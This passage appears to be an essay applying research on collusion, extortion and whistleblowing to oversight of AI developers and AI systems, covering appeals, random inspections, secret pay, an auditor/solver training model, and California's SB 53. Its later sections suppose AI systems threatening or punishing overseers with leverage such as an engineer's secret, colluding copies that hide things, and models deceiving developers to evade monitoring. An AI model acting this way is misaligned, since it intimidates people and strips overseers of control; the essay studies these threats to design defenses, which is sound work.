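Mishra (2005), in *Optimal enforcement policies under the threat of collusion and extortion*, designs an appeal that works with a high reward for reporting violations to stop both collusion and extortion. The reward deters collusion, and the appeal prevents the false charges that the reward would otherwise encourage.

Suppose the fine is 40, an appeal costs the factory 60, and the tribunal reaches the right answer 80% of the time. A factory that wins pays no fine and receives compensation *T*. An innocent factory will appeal if

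0.8 × (*T* + 40) ≥ 60

so *T* must be at least 35. A guilty factory wins only 20% of the time, so it won't appeal unless *T* is above 260. Compensation of 100 therefore attracts innocent factories and no guilty ones. If the inspector has to pay that 100, false charges lose money, and the inspector stops making them.

Without compensation, the appeal doesn't protect anyone from a fine of 40. An innocent factory would have to spend 60 for an 80% chance of saving 40, so it pays up instead. A false fine of 200 would be worth appealing. Costly appeals therefore leave people most exposed to small false charges.

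This can distort the rules. If light pollution carries a slightly smaller fine than heavy pollution, an inspector can call light pollution heavy, knowing that the factory won't appeal over the difference. Mishra shows that punishing both equally may be best, even when the light pollution does more good than harm. Permitting some minor offences can also be best.

For an AI developer, the main drawback of an appeal is delay. If an appeal would take three months, a developer about to launch a product might accept an unfair criticism, or do the reviewer a favour to have it removed. A ruling within a week would make the reviewer's threat much weaker.

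Developers can also use appeals to intimidate honest reviewers. Mishra notes that the model leaves no scope for frivolous appeals, but in practice a developer with a large legal budget could threaten a small evaluator with repeated appeals. If the tribunal is wrong 20% of the time, an honest evaluator who must pay compensation after every defeat would have good reason to be afraid. A regulator could reduce that risk by making reviewers pay only for reports they falsified, though falsification is harder to prove.

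### Reporting without exposing the informant

Suppose a regulator inspects a developer whenever its reviewer complains, and never otherwise. The developer warns the reviewer that it will end their contract if there is an inspection. Any inspection shows the developer that the reviewer complained, even if the complaint was anonymous. If the threat keeps the reviewer silent, there is no inspection, and the developer never has to carry out the threat and find a replacement.

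Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, show that a principal who responds too closely to reports will stop receiving them. The principal has to weaken the link between reports and action by sometimes acting without a report or not acting on one.

Suppose the regulator randomly selects for inspection 70% of developers whose reviewers complain and 20% of the rest. If one reviewer in ten complains, only 28% of inspections follow a complaint, so a developer that drops its reviewer after every inspection will usually drop one who kept quiet as instructed. Complaining also raises the reviewer's risk of losing the contract by only 50 percentage points, instead of the 100 it would if the regulator inspected after every complaint and never otherwise. The developer therefore needs a threat twice as severe to deter the reviewer as strongly. The drawback is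 that the regulator inspects some developers needlessly and doesn't immediately inspect after some complaints.

Researchers have tried a related method in a Bangladeshi clothing company. VoxDev describes a telephone survey of 2,245 workers about harassment by their direct supervisors. Some workers answered in the ordinary way. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one.

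Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) report in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* that this raised complaints of physical harassment by 290%, from 1.5% of workers to about 6%. Complaints of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8%, and complaints of threats by 45%, from 9.9%. The survey can't show which complaints were true, but the ordinary method had probably missed most of the physical and sexual harassment.

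The company can still estimate the true rate because it knows what share of answers the survey turns into complaints. If that share is 20% and 24.8% of the final answers are complaints, the true rate is (24.8 − 20) ÷ 80, or 6%. This works for thousands of workers but not for four evaluators, so random inspections are more practical for a group that small.

Heavier penalties for offenders can make informants' reports less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model an offender with several potential victims. When the penalty is very large compared with the benefit of the crime, each victim wants to report only if others will. Reports then depend on what each victim expects the others to do and reveal little about what happened. Crime also becomes more likely. One of the paper's remedies is a smaller penalty.

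### Keeping the reviewer's pay secret

A developer that wants to bribe a reviewer has to guess how much the reviewer stands to lose. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, suggest making the guess more difficult by randomly varying supervisors' pay and keeping it secret from those they supervise.

Suppose breaking a rule is worth 50 to a developer and a bad report costs it 100. The regulator catches half of all false reports and dismisses the reviewers who wrote them. If every reviewer earns 100 more than they could elsewhere, a false report costs them 50 on average, so they won't accept a bribe below 50. At that price the developer gains nothing by breaking the rule.

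The regulator can get the same result at half the cost by paying the extra 100 to only half the reviewers, chosen at random. A developer that breaks the rule and offers a token bribe will succeed half the time and otherwise get a bad report and lose 100. Its average loss of 50 cancels its gain. Ortner and Chassang find savings above 50% under plausible assumptions in the simplest version of their model.

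Secret pay can also backfire. Developers already have to guess what bribe a reviewer would accept, because reviewers differ in how guilty they would feel about lying. Depending on how that guilt varies, adding randomness through pay can make bribery easier to arrange. The scheme also fails if reviewers can prove to a developer what they earn, and it does little against intimidation, since reviewers without the extra pay have less to lose by giving in to a threat.

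Ortner and Chassang warn that reported violations can fall under such a scheme while actual violations rise, because more reviewers are hiding what they find. A regulator therefore can't tell whether the scheme is working from a drop in reports alone.

### When deterrence makes checking less worthwhile

Punishing the supervised party can also weaken its supervisor's motive to check. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study two AI systems in training. A *solver* answers questions, and an *auditor* decides whether to check the answers. The auditor earns a reward *r* for catching a bad answer, loses *e* for a false alarm, and pays *c* for each check. At the point where neither system gains by changing its behaviour,

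share of good answers = (*r* − *c*) / (*r* + *e*)

share of answers checked = *g* / *d*

where *g* is what the solver gains from a bad answer and *d* is the difference in its reward between passing and being caught.

If the auditor's reward *r* is 10, *c* is 1 and *e* is 2, then 75% of answers are good. If *g* is 2 and the solver's penalty *d* is 8, the auditor checks 25% of answers. Doubling the penalty to 16 would discourage bad answers if the auditor kept checking as often, but the auditor responds by checking only 12.5% of answers, so the share of good answers stays at 75%. Doubling the auditor's reward to 20 instead raises that share to 86%.

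Agarwal and colleagues point out that this balance isn't stable, so systems in training may drift away from it. They propose continually changing the rewards as the two systems learn. In a test with small Qwen coding models, the share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62% to 29% with changing rewards, compared with 61% under a simple fixed reward. On a separate set of problems, the share was 57% with changing rewards and 84% with the fixed reward, although the solver with changing rewards declined more problems and solved fewer overall. Each result comes from a single training run. The comparison supports changing the rewards, but it isn't direct evidence that heavier penalties made the auditor check less.

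The same thing could happen to human reviewers. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last ten releases has little reason to look hard at the eleventh. Planted faults would help because they give reviewers something to find even when developers behave well.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a remedy for intimidation. It forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting it. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

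The Act also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their punishment, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This would have helped the Boeing inspectors, whose managers could retaliate covertly by giving them a small pay rise.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so they exclude outside testers. An engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company with the power to act, but not to journalists.

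Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally and send them monthly updates. But if only three people knew about a failed test, and the company starts asking about it a day after one of them reports it, anonymity won't protect the person who complained for long. A company could hide the source better by also reviewing some projects at random.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people, including self-employed contractors, and forbids cancelling a contract for services as a reprisal. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. An evaluator who lost a contract for reporting a breach would therefore have a stronger claim in Europe, but might find it harder to challenge a developer that waited for the contract to end and then hired someone else.

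Neither law does much about collusion, because both protect people who want to speak up, and a reviewer who is happy with a side deal doesn't want to report it. SB 53 offers that reviewer no reward or leniency for confessing, so a colleague outside the deal would have to expose it.

### Threats from a system that cannot be fined

An AI system has no money to lose, so a regulator would have to fine its developer. The prospect of a fine gives the developer a reason to prevent threats, but also a reason to hide them, perhaps by pressing the overseer to say nothing. The regulator could make hiding them less attractive by punishing concealment much more severely than the threats themselves.

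SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A system that threatened an overseer without deceiving anyone might not meet that definition.

A developer can penalise the system through training, but Agarwal and colleagues present their training method as an addition to containment and access limits, which should stay in place.

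**Immunity** is useful for the overseer. A company can promise not to punish anyone for a secret that an AI system threatens to reveal, or for a false report they withdraw promptly. If the secret is an engineer's affair, the company can protect the engineer's job but not their marriage, so the AI system keeps some leverage.

Leniency for agents that confess is less useful. Copies of a system that share a goal may have little reason to confess first, and rewarding agents for accusing each other could teach them to make false accusations. Asking Cahyono's colluding agents directly worked, but a system deliberately hiding something might not answer truthfully.

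**Appeals** protect a well-behaved system from a false report, which keeps bad data out of its training. They do nothing for a frightened overseer.

**Protected reporting** is the most promising of these tools, provided the system can't read the reporting channel. A company could also suspend its AI agents at random for inspection, so that a suspension doesn't reveal that someone has complained. This works less well against an AI system than against a developer, which loses a useful reviewer each time it retaliates. An AI system loses almost nothing by sending a damaging email, so it might punish its overseer after every suspension. The company should therefore cut off the system's access to email and the web before it can detect a complaint.

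The last column of the table shows where a remedy for one problem can feed another.

| Tool | Against collusion | Against extortion by the supervisor | Against intimidation of the supervisor | What it can feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for one side | Weak | Strong if reporting is cheap and safe | Useful if the supervisor gets the immunity | Collusion, by helping the payer enforce the deal |
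| Leniency for the first to confess | Strong if the parties distrust each other | Only if the victim helped with a false report | Only if the supervisor filed a false report | Extortion, if the party who made the threat can confess first |
| Reward for reporting a side deal | Strong if the supervisor learns something from the negotiation | None | Some, if the threat comes with an offer | Extortion, unless the supervised party can report it |
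| Appeals | Only with a high reward for reporting violations | Strong if quick and cheap | None | Intimidation, through repeated appeals |
| Protected reporting with random inspections | Only through colleagues | Useful if the supervised party can report too | Strong against developers, weaker against AI systems | False complaints |
| Secret, varied pay | Strong in some conditions | Little | Little | Intimidation of supervisors without the extra pay |
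| Heavier penalties for the supervised party | Mixed, because a guilty party will pay a larger bribe | None | None | Extortion, by making a false report more frightening; also less checking |
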